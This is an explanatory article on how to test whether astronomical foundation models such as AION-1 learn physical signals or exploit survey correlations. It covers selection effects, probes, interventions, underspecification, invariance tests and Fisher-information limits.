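# How to tell whether a scientific foundation model has learned physics or only correlations in its data

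## Scientific foundation models and the correlations in survey data

A scientific foundation model is a large neural network trained once on broad scientific data and then adapted to many different measurements. A neural network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and training tunes them until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Astronomers have built foundation models on galaxy images, stellar spectra and records of how stars vary in brightness, and other groups have built them on fluid flows, proteins and single cells. These models are appealing largely because labelled data are scarce. A survey telescope can image a billion galaxies, but reliable labels, such as mass, age or composition, exist for only a small and often unrepresentative fraction of them. A network that has learned the patterns in the unlabelled data may need only a few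 hundred labelled examples for a new task.

Accurate predictions alone do not show that a scientific foundation model has learned physics. A general-purpose network, for example, can predict orbits without recovering Newton's mechanics. In *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, Zhao and Ting (2026) describe a model that predicts a star's metal content (astronomers call any element heavier than helium a metal). The model may rely on the dark absorption lines that these elements leave in the star's light, on the star's temperature, which correlates with metal content in the training set, or on a quirk of the survey's calibration. Any of these signals improves predictions for stars like those in the training set, but only the absorption lines remain reliable when the population or the instrument changes. Determining which signal the model uses requires some knowledge of how the model works and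 how its data were produced.

### How AION-1 turns observations into predictions

AION-1 is an openly released astronomical model in three sizes, from 300 million to about 3 billion parameters. Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars from five surveys. The Legacy Surveys supply images of about 122 million galaxies, and the Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC) survey adds deeper and sharper images of another 2.5 million. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS) and the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) together contribute about five million spectra, which show how an object's light is spread over wavelength. The Gaia satellite supplies coarse spectra of Milky Way stars, along with their brightness, sky position and parallax, the small yearly shift in apparent position used to calculate a star's distance.

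AION-1 handles 39 kinds of data. Many of its inputs are catalogue products, meaning quantities or maps that a survey's software derived from the raw observations. They include a galaxy's brightness in each colour filter, its size, ellipticity and redshift (the fractional stretching of its light, from which astronomers infer distance), and a map of where the software found objects in the image.

Tokenisers first convert all this into tokens, which are codes from a fixed list. An image of 96 by 96 pixels becomes a grid of 24 by 24 tokens, each with roughly 4,000 possible values, and a spectrum becomes 273 tokens, each with 1,024 possible values. Most single numbers, such as a brightness, become one token. The tokeniser sorts these numbers into 1,024 bins, spaced so that each bin holds about the same share of the training objects.

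Training then works by hiding tokens. For each object the procedure shows the network up to 256 tokens and asks it for the values of up to 128 others. An encoder processes the visible tokens. A decoder receives the type and position of each missing token, without its value, and returns a probability for every possible code. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(\text{hidden token}_t \mid \text{visible tokens}),$$

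which falls as the network puts more probability on the true codes. In one example the visible tokens might be a few image patches and a brightness, and the hidden one a redshift. No person has to label anything.

The loss rewards any regularity that makes a hidden token easier to predict, whatever its origin. Each token carries a learned tag for its data type and source instrument, so the network can always use the telescope's identity. Kendiukhov (2026) points out in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* that catalogue products are an especially easy source of such regularities, because software computed them from the same pixels that the model receives. In that audit, AION-1 followed the object map even where the map contradicted the image.

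After training, users normally discard the decoder and freeze the encoder, so that its parameters no longer change. They keep the representation, the vector of numbers that encodes an input at some layer of the model. In the smallest AION-1 model, each token has a vector of 768 numbers, and averaging these vectors, with equal or learned weights, gives one vector per object. Users then train a head, a small network that turns the representation into a specific prediction, such as a galaxy's mass.

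Parker and colleagues tested this arrangement on about 120,000 galaxies with known properties, training the heads on 80% and scoring them on the other 20%. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always returns the sample average. For redshift, the smallest AION-1 scored 0.75 from catalogue brightness, 0.93 with the image added, and 1.00 (rounded) with the spectrum added as well. *JAISP* (2026) also uses frozen features with small heads, applying them to joint images from the Rubin Observatory and the Euclid space telescope.

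Scoring a model on randomly held-out objects is a fairly narrow test, though, because the test galaxies come from the same surveys, passed the same quality cuts and went through the same software as the training galaxies. Zhao and Ting therefore distinguish generalisation, meaning success on new objects from the same population, from transfer, meaning success after the instrument, population or task has changed. They call a network a "foundation model" only if its representations transfer, and they find that clear demonstrations of this are rare in astronomy.

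### From a galaxy to a row in a catalogue

A survey record is the last step in a chain of causes that starts with an object's physical state, including its mass, temperature, composition and age. That state determines the light the object emits, and distance determines how much of that light reaches us and how much its wavelengths have stretched.

Then comes the measurement. Mercader-Perez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What's Real*, write it as

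$$\text{Observation} = f(\text{Signal}, \text{Instrument}) + \text{Noise}.$$

The function $f$ covers the blur from the atmosphere and optics, the response of the detector, and the depth of the exposure. The same galaxy can look markedly different through two telescopes. Observing conditions also vary across the sky within a single survey, so neighbouring objects tend to share them.

A survey catalogue includes only some of the objects whose light reaches the telescope. Astronomers describe this filtering with a selection function, which *Selection Functions in Astronomical Data Modeling* (2021) defines as the probability that an object with given attributes appears in a given catalogue. An imaging survey records whatever is bright enough in its field, while a spectroscopic survey takes its targets from an earlier catalogue, often by colour, as *Three-dimensional extinction mapping and selection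 effects* (2015) explains. AION-1's training set was filtered further. Parker and colleagues kept Legacy galaxies only if they were above a brightness limit. They also paired surveys by matching positions to within one arcsecond, which they say may favour bright, isolated, well-centred objects.

Finally, software fits models of brightness, shape or redshift to the recorded data to produce the catalogue values. These values differ from the true physical quantities because every fit has measurement error and depends on the model's assumptions.

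As a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, the main line is short:

physical state → emitted signal → recorded data → catalogue values

An arrow also runs from instrument and observing conditions to the recorded data, and another from the software's assumptions to the catalogue values. Another node represents whether the object entered the sample. Arrows run to it from the recorded data and, where an earlier catalogue supplied the targets, from that catalogue's values. *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020) argues that realistic diagrams of human field studies should always include such a selection node. Sky surveys need one for the same reason, because the analyst sees only the objects that entered the sample.

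### Five sources of predictive success

A model can exploit any association in the finished records. Five sources of association matter here, and each appears in a different place in the diagram.

A model can estimate a quantity from a signal that the quantity physically produces. Iron in a star's atmosphere, for example, absorbs light at many fixed wavelengths. If the iron lines near 4,000 ångströms are strong, those near 5,000 should be correspondingly strong, and *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) gives this as a regularity that a network must learn in order to fill in hidden stretches of a spectrum. A head that estimates iron content from the depth of these lines uses an effect of the iron itself, which corresponds to the main line of the diagram.

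A model may rely on a correlation between two properties that is real in the sampled population but need not hold for an individual object or a different population. In *Estimating [α/Fe] from Gaia low-resolution BP/RP spectra using the ExtraTrees algorithm* (2022), Gavel and colleagues tried to predict the ratio of the alpha elements (oxygen, magnesium, silicon and a few others) to iron from Gaia spectra, which are too coarse to show individual lines. *Metallicity and α-abundance for 48 million stars in low-extinction regions* (2024) reports that their model, trained on real spectra, gave realistic values for cool stars but failed on synthetic spectra computed from theory. That failure alone would prove little, because synthetic spectra also differ from real ones in other ways. Stronger evidence is that the model worked only for stars with the training sample's correlations between the alpha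 ratio and properties such as iron content. Gavel and colleagues concluded that it relied on those correlations rather than on the effect of the alpha elements on the spectrum.

The way objects are selected for a dataset can create or change an association in it. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so, ignoring redshift, a galaxy twice as far away must be four times as luminous to pass the same brightness limit. Luminous galaxies tend to be massive, so the distant galaxies in a brightness-limited sample are mostly massive, even if the full population has the same mix of masses everywhere. A model can then improve its mass estimates merely by detecting that a galaxy is far away. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) attributes the link between mass and redshift in its galaxy sample mainly to this selection effect, known as Malmquist bias.

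*Nature versus nurture in galaxy formation* (2024) illustrates this general mechanism with a vaccine that in rare cases puts people in hospital and a disease that also does. Among hospital patients, the vaccine and the disease become associated regardless of whether one affects the other.

A model can also learn traces of the instrument or the pipeline. SDSS and its successor programme BOSS collected light through optical fibres of different widths, and AION-1's training data combine spectra from both. Because BOSS mostly targeted more distant galaxies, a model could in principle recognise which fibre a spectrum came through and adjust its redshift estimate accordingly, without using the spectral lines. That example is hypothetical, but AION-1's representations do contain instrument traces. When Mercader-Perez and colleagues ranked about 100,000 HSC galaxies by how unusual their AION-1 representations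 were, the top twelve included several with saturated pixels, coloured bands or heavy noise. The ranking doesn't show whether any particular prediction head relies on these traces.

Labels can also carry traces of the software that produced them. Zhao and Ting note that many reference values come from model fits, so a network that reproduces them scores highly by imitating the fitting software, including its systematic errors.

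**Recall of near-identical training examples.** Surveys often observe the same object several times. *Preparing for advanced LIGO* (2017) describes a catalogue that separates stars from galaxies, with about three million training entries, where a random split would have put the same source on both sides. Its makers split the entries by object identifier instead. How much repeated entries inflate a score depends on the learner. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of up to 2,047 datasets, a duplication rate of 5% raised scores by 0.29 standard deviations for naive Bayes, a simple method that can memorise little, and by 0.92 for nearest-neighbour prediction, which stores its training set. These figures come from small conventional learners and do not carry over to foundation models, but large networks also have ample capacity to memorise. As a precaution, Parker and colleagues used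 only stars from patches of sky withheld from AION-1's training in their stellar test.

A single score can draw on several of these sources. From Gaia brightness measurements alone, the smallest AION-1 model predicted stellar iron content with an $R^2$ of 0.58. Adding parallax and sky position raised this to 0.70, while the scores for temperature and surface gravity did not change. Coordinates help to place a star in the Milky Way's disc or in its surrounding halo, whose stars tend to contain less iron. This is a population correlation, since a star's coordinates do not determine its iron content. But parallax also gives the star's distance and so its true luminosity, which depends on composition at a given colour. Position also gives some indication of how much dust has reddened the light. Because parallax and coordinates were added together, the comparison does not show how much each of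 these explanations contributed to the gain.

### When a correlation counts as spurious

Whether an association is spurious depends on the claim it is used to support. The alpha ratios that Gavel and colleagues predicted are informative about cool stars that resemble the training sample, so an astronomer can use them to list promising targets for a better spectrograph. The association becomes a problem when someone claims that the model measured the alpha content of a particular star.

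A little probability theory shows why. Let $x$ be the spectrum, $y$ the alpha ratio, and $w$ the properties that visibly shape the spectrum, such as temperature and iron content. Suppose that among stars with equal $w$ the spectrum carries no trace of $y$. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big(\mathbb{E}(y \mid w) \mid x\big).$$

The model estimates $w$ from the spectrum and returns the average alpha ratio of stars with that $w$. Two stars with the same temperature and iron content receive the same prediction, apart from noise, however much their alpha ratios differ. The model can still score well. If $w$ can be determined exactly from the spectrum and $y$ is linearly related to one component of $w$ with a correlation of 0.9, $R^2$ is 0.81, even though the model has no information about how any star differs from the average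 for its $w$.

Astronomers are often looking for those departures. The Milky Way long ago absorbed a smaller galaxy, now called Gaia-Enceladus, and many of that galaxy's stars have a lower alpha ratio than native stars with the same iron content. A predictor that had learned only the relation for native stars would assign these stars the native value, hiding the evidence of their origin.

The usefulness of other correlations in the diagram also depends on the question being asked. A link between mass and distance that comes from a brightness limit can help fill in missing masses within that survey, but it is not evidence that distant galaxies really are more massive. Saturated pixels are a nuisance to someone studying galaxies, but they are the signal that someone checking the camera needs.

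### Tools for examining a trained model

A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict a known quantity from a representation. It may have the same form as a head, but its purpose is diagnostic. If a probe succeeds, the representation contains information about the quantity, but the model's own predictions may not depend on that information.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns without a list of known quantities. Researchers hope that individual directions will correspond to single recognisable properties, such as a spiral arm or a satellite trail.

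An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or a representation, with everything else held fixed, to see how the output changes. A researcher might move the object map without changing any pixels, or add a chosen vector to the representation at one layer and let the remaining layers run. Because almost any disturbance can shift an output a little, a careful experiment includes a matched control, a change of similar size that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right. For instance, Kendiukhov compared edits to AION-1's object map with a shift in the token for one sky coordinate, which should not change a galaxy's estimated brightness or size.

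## Stating the claim and its rival explanations before testing

The claim that a model "has learned the physics" is too vague to test, because it is compatible with almost any experimental result. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call a claim about a model falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. To meet that standard, a tester has to specify the physical quantity, the part of the model, the population of objects and the size of the expected effect. The tester also has to state the rival explanations just as specifically, because a result supports the claim only if at least one rival predicted a different result.

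### Five claims that can fail

For a model that uses a star's spectrum to predict how much of one element the star contains, the claim "it has learned the physics" could mean any of five things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the abundance from the representation | A probe of a stated form predicts abundance for held-out stars | The probe does no better than one trained on shuffled abundances |
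| The reading survives matching on nuisance variables | Among stars of equal temperature, metal content and noise level, the probe still tracks abundance | The relation vanishes within matched groups, in a sample large enough to show it |
| A named head uses the abundance signal | Changing the spectral line, or its encoding in the representation, shifts the head's output by the predicted amount | The output shifts no more than under a matched control |
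| The dependence holds across instruments and populations | The head responds equally to the same abundance change with another spectrograph and in another group of stars | The response changes by more than a tolerance fixed beforehand |
| The model extends the law to new tasks | After a little training on a different task that the same law governs, its predictions obey the law | The predictions fit the new examples but follow another rule |

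The claim should state the form of the probe, because a failed linear probe does not rule out a nonlinear encoding that a head could still use.

A tester can examine the claims in stages, as researchers have done with a neutrino model, but no single claim implies all the others. For example, Gavel and colleagues could predict alpha ratios from Gaia spectra, but only where the correlations in the training sample held.

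Even if a probe can still read a quantity after matching, the model may not use it to make a prediction. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set of models only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the models started from random vectors instead, accuracy for that design dropped to 61%. Similarly, a scientific foundation model's representation contains information from pretraining that a particular head may ignore.

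Using a physical feature and behaving consistently across conditions are also separate properties. A head may rely on a genuine iron line in sharp spectra but respond differently to coarse ones, where the line merges with its neighbours. A head that relies only on overall metal content will behave consistently on every instrument, and in every population that shares the same correlation. And a model that applies a law to new tasks can still have an older head that doesn't use the law, if a shortcut scored just as well on that head's training data.

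### An accurate predictor that is a poor measurement

A small calculation shows why accuracy cannot decide between these claims. Let $m$ be a star's metallicity (its overall metal content) and $a$ the abundance of one element, both scaled to mean zero and variance one. They are jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.9. The spectrum gives $m$ exactly and contains one weak line, $s = a + n$, where the noise $n$ has variance 1 and is independent of $m$ and $a$.

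Start with $m$ alone. The best slope is the covariance of $a$ and $m$ divided by the variance of $m$, which is 0.9, so

$$a = 0.9\,m + u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(u) = 1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19.$$

Here $u$ is the star's departure from the average for its metallicity. A predictor that returns $0.9m$ captures none of $u$, which is why its $R^2$ is 0.81, the value given earlier for this correlation.

The line carries information about $u$. Subtracting the part that $m$ already explains leaves $s - 0.9m = u + n$, which has variance 1.19. The best estimate of $u$ multiplies this remainder by

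$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,\,u+n)}{\mathrm{Var}(u+n)} = \frac{0.19}{1.19} \approx 0.16.$$

The best predictor from both signals is therefore

$$\hat a = 0.9\,m + 0.16\,(s - 0.9\,m) \approx 0.76\,m + 0.16\,s.$$

Its remaining error variance is $0.19 \times (1-k) \approx 0.16$, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.84.

Stars that formed in another galaxy might have an abundance 0.5 higher than usual at the same metallicity. For a group of such stars, the line $s$ rises by 0.5 on average, but $\hat a$ rises by only $0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.08$. Averaging over more stars removes the noise, but the average rise in $\hat a$ stays at 0.08.

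| Estimate of $a$ | $R^2$ | Average shift when $a$ rises by 0.5 at fixed $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0.9m$ | 0.81 | 0 |
| $0.76m + 0.16s$ | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| $0.5s$ (best use of the line alone) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $s$ | 0 | 0.50 |

The estimate $s$ is the only one that changes by the right amount, but its $R^2$ is zero because its noise for a single star is as large as the whole spread in abundance. Averaging over 400 stars reduces that noise to 0.05, which makes $s$ a good measure of the group's average abundance. The statistically optimal predictor is better than $s$ for guessing one star's abundance but poor for discovering that a group is unusual.

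The factor $k$ is a case of what statisticians call attenuation. For a regression on one noisy input, Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, writes it as

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma_x/\sigma_{\text{range}})^2},$$

with $\sigma_x$ the input noise and $\sigma_{\text{range}}$ the true spread of the signal. When the noise equals the spread, the response halves, and neither more training data nor better labels restore it. For a spectral feature that varies by about 10% between stars, Ting finds a loss of 1% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 and 50% at a ratio of 10, which is typical of distant targets in large surveys. The correlation with metallicity makes matters worse in the abundance example. The spread that counts is that of $a$ at fixed $m$, so the response falls from one half to about one sixth. Real spectra usually offer several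 lines, which helps. Ten equally weak lines with independent noise would raise $k$ to 0.66. A sequel, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), proposes a network called LatentNN as a remedy for attenuation.

Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, describe the same problem in Bayesian terms, saying that a regression's output resembles an estimate that already includes the training set as a prior. They simulated stars whose average age falls with distance from the Galaxy's centre, trained a network on 4,096 of them, and applied it to 100,000 more from the same distribution. The predicted ages of individual stars showed no strong bias, but when averaged by distance they gave a relation that was wrong at the edges by 30 times its statistical error. The training labels alone gave a less precise but correct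 answer. Hogg and Villar conclude that catalogues made by regression are unsafe for studies of whole populations, and the calculation above supports this conclusion wherever the signal is weak.

### Equally accurate models with different dependences

An ideal learner would find the weight of 0.16 on the line. A real training run might return $0.9m$ instead, which lowers $R^2$ by 0.03, about the sampling error of the score for a test set of 100 stars. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors with nearly the same held-out error. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting parameters, then determine which predictor it returns.

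The observation is older than the name. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Kurosawa's film in which several coherent accounts of one event coexist, as *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) recounts. Later work made it precise. The Rashomon set, in the version given by *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), contains every model $f$ of a given class whose test error is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a satisfactory reference model $f_0$:

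$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathrm{err}(f) \le \mathrm{err}(f_0) + \epsilon\}.$$

D'Amour and colleagues showed how much the members of such a set can differ. They trained one image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between runs. On heavily pixelated copies, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, and a run's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not clearly predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Thirty classifiers adapted from the same pretrained network showed a similar pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones.

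Two of their medical cases are closer to survey science. In one, ten models for detecting eye disease differed only in their starting values at the final training stage. Two of them had almost identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but markedly different calibration on a fifth. In the other, the team built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic variants. Many of these variants are nearly interchangeable because people tend to inherit them together, and each predictor used a different selection from among them. All the predictors did about equally well on British participants, but their scores on non-British participants varied far more, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135. Metallicity and abundance are likewise nearly interchangeable until the stellar population changes.

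D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, in which several solutions fit the training data equally well, from structural failure, in which the shortcut fits them better. A tester can tell the two apart by retraining the model with several seeds. If every copy under-responds to abundance by the same factor, the shortcut comes from the training data, as in the calculation above. If the copies disagree, the data don't determine which solution the model learns, and further constraints or more varied data could settle it.

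Recent work extends this idea from models' predictions to the reasons behind them. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained sets of models to implement different functions and concluded that, without further assumptions, ordinary test accuracy cannot identify which model will work in other settings. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines models that reach the same decision about an input from different evidence. It compares their attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed, but cautions that different attributions do not prove different mechanisms. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. A finding about one trained network therefore may not hold for others with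 the same architecture and training data.

### Invariance across environments

Data from several settings can help to separate dependences that a single test set leaves mixed. Call each setting an environment $e$. It could be a survey, an observing season or a stellar population. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider a target $Y$ and a set $S$ of input variables, written $X_S$. The set is invariant if

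$$P(Y^e \mid X^e_S = x) = P(Y^{f} \mid X^{f}_S = x) \quad \text{for all environments } e, f.$$

Once the inputs in $S$ are known, knowing the environment does not help predict $Y$. The direct causes of $Y$ have this property if the environments do not change the mechanism that produces $Y$ and no hidden variable confounds it. Peters and colleagues test every set of inputs and keep only the inputs common to all sets that pass. With high probability, every input they keep is a direct cause, but they may keep none.

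*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) extends the definition to learned representations, which are invariant if the same head is optimal in every environment. Its example has a cause $X_1$ of variance $\sigma^2$, a target $Y$ equal to $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $X_2$ equal to $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Regression on both inputs gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in an environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and 0.95 in one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of 1 in both, so the cause is the stable predictor, although the effect predicts $Y$ more accurately.

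That result must be applied carefully in astronomy, where the usual task is to infer a cause from its effects. A star's abundance produces the line, so the line corresponds to $X_2$. If the correlation between $m$ and $a$ were 0.5 in another population, the same derivation would give weights of 0.29 on $m$ and 0.43 on $s$, instead of 0.76 and 0.16. The best predictor would change even though the physics of the line stayed the same, so a tester who required $P(a \mid \text{spectrum})$ to be constant would wrongly conclude that the line is unreliable.

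Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, derive the appropriate condition. Let $Z$ be something that should not affect the prediction $f(X)$, such as the telescope. If $Y$ causes $X$, a predictor that ignores changes in $Z$ must satisfy

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y,$$

meaning that among objects with the same true $Y$, the prediction is statistically independent of $Z$. With $Z = m$, the best predictor in the abundance example fails this check, because at fixed $a$ it rises by 0.76 for each unit of metallicity. The raw line $s$ passes. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, since the condition concerns distributions and an omitted variable can conceal a dependence. The check also needs precise, independent abundances. If a tester groups stars by noisy ones, even a sound predictor will appear to depend on metallicity.

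Passing an invariance test can be very weak evidence that a model has learned physics. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves that any set of variables passes if it contains all the direct causes of $Y$ and none of its effects, however many irrelevant variables it includes. Almost anything passes when the environments hardly differ. According to *GRIT* (2025), even a representation with no information passes if the labels have the same distribution in every environment. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) adds that artefacts of the measurement pipeline can pass if they persist across datasets. For example, if every survey in a test used the same fitting software, the software's systematic errors would appear in all of them and look like a law of nature.

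Failing an invariance test can also be misleading. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) shows that a shift in unobserved causes of the target can break the invariance of the observed causes, and that invariant predictors can then do worse than ordinary ones. The environments must also overlap. If one survey contains only bright nearby stars and the other only faint distant ones, we cannot tell from their data whether the same relation holds in both. The statistical test itself may be faulty too. Patel tried two natural designs that should have rejected truly invariant sets 5% of the time, but they rejected them 49% and 100% of the time.

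### Fixing thresholds, controls and splits in advance

A threshold should be based on the shifts expected under the rival explanations. In the abundance example, a head that uses only metallicity should shift by 0 when $a$ rises by 0.5, an optimal predictor by 0.08 and an unbiased measurement by 0.5. The sample size also depends on these numbers. At fixed $m$, the optimal predictor scatters by about 0.17 from star to star, so the difference between two groups of $N$ stars has a standard error of $0.17\sqrt{2/N}$. Each group needs about 90 stars for a shift of 0.08 to be three times that error. With only 20 stars per group, a null result would not rule out the optimal predictor.

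Controls should show what the method finds when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on null models, for example a network with random weights, a randomly rotated representation or shuffled labels. Under the null hypothesis, the real model has a $1/(B+1)$ chance of scoring higher than all $B$ null models, so 99 null models are enough for a significance level of 1%. Shuffled labels show how well the probe can fit noise, and random weights show how much of the probe's result depends on training. For interventions that delete directions from a representation, *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control that deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions.

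The held-out data should also match the claim. D'Amour and colleagues list three kinds of stress test, each relevant to one of the claims above. Scoring subgroups separately helps test matching, using a shifted dataset helps test stability, and comparing pairs of inputs that differ in one respect helps test use. Randomly shuffling the data makes the shifted-dataset test impossible because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, it destroys the record of how the data change from source to source. A tester should therefore keep the labels for survey, field and observing date, and set aside at least one whole instrument or population. The tester can then use the remaining data to choose the layer, probe and nuisance variables, but should not look at the reserved set until those choices are final, because otherwise they can keep adjusting the analysis until it passes.

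### Judging an interpretation by its predictions

In a position paper, Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation can serve as a form of evaluation if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their case rests largely on a thought experiment in which every doctor in the training text is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes a translation model choose a masculine word could represent either "doctor" or "male", and no example from the training distribution can distinguish the two. The two interpretations make different predictions only for female doctors and for men in other jobs. A direction in an astronomical model that tracks both metallicity and abundance is ambiguous in the same way, and stars that don't follow the usual relation between the two would resolve the ambiguity.

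Some experiments support this. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small networks on artificial tasks that more than one rule solves perfectly. They predicted which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar data using only its internal patterns on familiar data. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses internal variables that causally affect a language model's answers to predict whether the model will answer correctly in new conditions.

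The best objection also comes from Li and colleagues, who disabled the internal patterns and found that some had been suppressing the rule whose use those patterns predicted. A pattern can reliably predict a behavior without being the mechanism that produces it. Successful prediction is therefore good evidence for expecting a model to fail on a new survey, but the claim that a head uses a quantity still requires an intervention.

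Lee and colleagues rate four families of current methods, and none meets all three criteria. They consider probing reproducible but only possibly falsifiable or predictive. They judge sparse autoencoders not reproducible, partly because the directions an autoencoder finds depend on its training data. Several directions may also influence the same behaviour, and there is no principled way to pick the true cause.

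When labels are plentiful, anyone with the data to check such a prediction can test the model directly on those data and skip the interpretation. Labels are seldom plentiful for a new instrument or a rare kind of star, and interpretation can then be worth the effort because it helps researchers choose which few objects to observe.

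## Checking that the physical signal reaches the model

A model cannot measure a quantity that leaves too faint a trace in its input. If it predicts that quantity accurately anyway, it must be using something else, usually a population correlation. A tester can check whether the trace is strong enough before examining the model, using only a physical simulation of the data and a description of the noise. The instrument may fail to record the signal, or the tokeniser may discard it before it reaches the network.

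### Computing an information limit

Fisher information measures how strongly the data respond to a quantity, relative to the noise. Suppose a simulator gives the expected flux $f_i(\theta)$ in each pixel $i$ of a spectrum, where $\theta$ is the quantity of interest, and the noise in each pixel is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Then

$$F(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \theta}\right)^2.$$

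To get the derivative, the tester runs the simulator twice with slightly different values of $\theta$ and divides the change in flux by the change in $\theta$. By the Cramér-Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of $\theta$ can have a standard deviation below $1/\sqrt{F}$.

Suppose $\theta$ is a star's alpha ratio in dex, a logarithmic unit in which 1 dex is a factor of ten. If raising the ratio by 1 dex lowers the flux by 5% in each of four pixels, and the noise is 1% per pixel, then $F = 4 \times (0.05/0.01)^2 = 100$ and the smallest possible standard deviation is 0.1 dex. The Milky Way's high-alpha and low-alpha stars differ by roughly 0.2 dex, so this spectrum would separate them moderately well. With 3% noise, this minimum rises to 0.3 dex, and we could no longer tell which group a single star belongs to.

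Real spectra depend on several quantities at once. A star's temperature and metal content may change the same pixels as its alpha ratio, and any estimate of the alpha ratio has to allow for the uncertainty in the others. The Fisher information is then a matrix with one row and one column per quantity, and the bound on each variance is the corresponding diagonal entry of the inverse matrix. With a single nuisance variable this reduces to

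$$\sigma_\theta \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{F_{\theta\theta}\,(1-\rho^2)}},$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the two patterns of flux change are, on a scale from −1 to 1. If metal content changes the flux in almost the same pattern as the alpha ratio, with $\rho = 0.95$, the limit in the example rises from 0.10 to 0.32 dex.

Because the bound covers only unbiased estimates, a model's error can legitimately fall below it. A predictor that returns the sample average for every star has an error equal to the spread of the sample, however poor the spectra are. A fairer benchmark combines the two. If the true values have a Gaussian spread $s$ and the spectrum alone gives a limit $\sigma$, a predictor that uses only the quantity's own signal has an expected error of at least

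$$\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{s^2}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

A markedly smaller error means either that the predictor is exploiting correlations with other properties or that the simulator understates the signal.

### The dispute over alpha elements in Gaia's spectra

Gaia's blue and red photometers (BP and RP) have recorded spectra of more than 220 million stars. Near 500 nanometres, features less than about 10 nanometres apart blur together in these spectra. Surveys with sharper spectra have measured abundances for only about ten million stars, so a reliable alpha ratio from BP/RP spectra would let astronomers trace the Milky Way's history with many more stars. Since 2021, astronomers have disagreed about whether the spectra contain enough information to measure the ratio.

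Gavel and colleagues, who concluded that their model relied on population correlations, trained the same algorithm on two kinds of data. The algorithm, ExtraTrees, averages the predictions of many partly random decision trees. They trained one model on 21,560 synthetic spectra, in which the alpha ratio was either 0.0 or 0.4 dex and did not correlate with the star's other properties. On held-out synthetic spectra with realistic noise, this model assigned cool stars to the right group 80–90% of the time, but near 6,000 K it did barely better than chance. On observed spectra, its alpha estimates were essentially random.

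The other model learned from 188,078 observed spectra, with alpha ratios from GALAH, a ground-based survey with much sharper spectra. Its root-mean-square error on held-out observed spectra was 0.06 dex. But on synthetic spectra whose alpha ratios differed by 0.4 dex, its average estimates differed by less than 0.05 dex. The two models also relied on very different wavelengths.

Inaccurate synthetic spectra could also explain these failures. Gavel and colleagues thought this unlikely because they expected flaws in the simulation to shift the estimates, not erase the information, but they called their conclusion slightly tentative. Their caution was justified, since one observed spectrum in their paper matches none of the synthetic spectra for stars with nearly the same properties, and decision trees cannot extrapolate beyond their training data.

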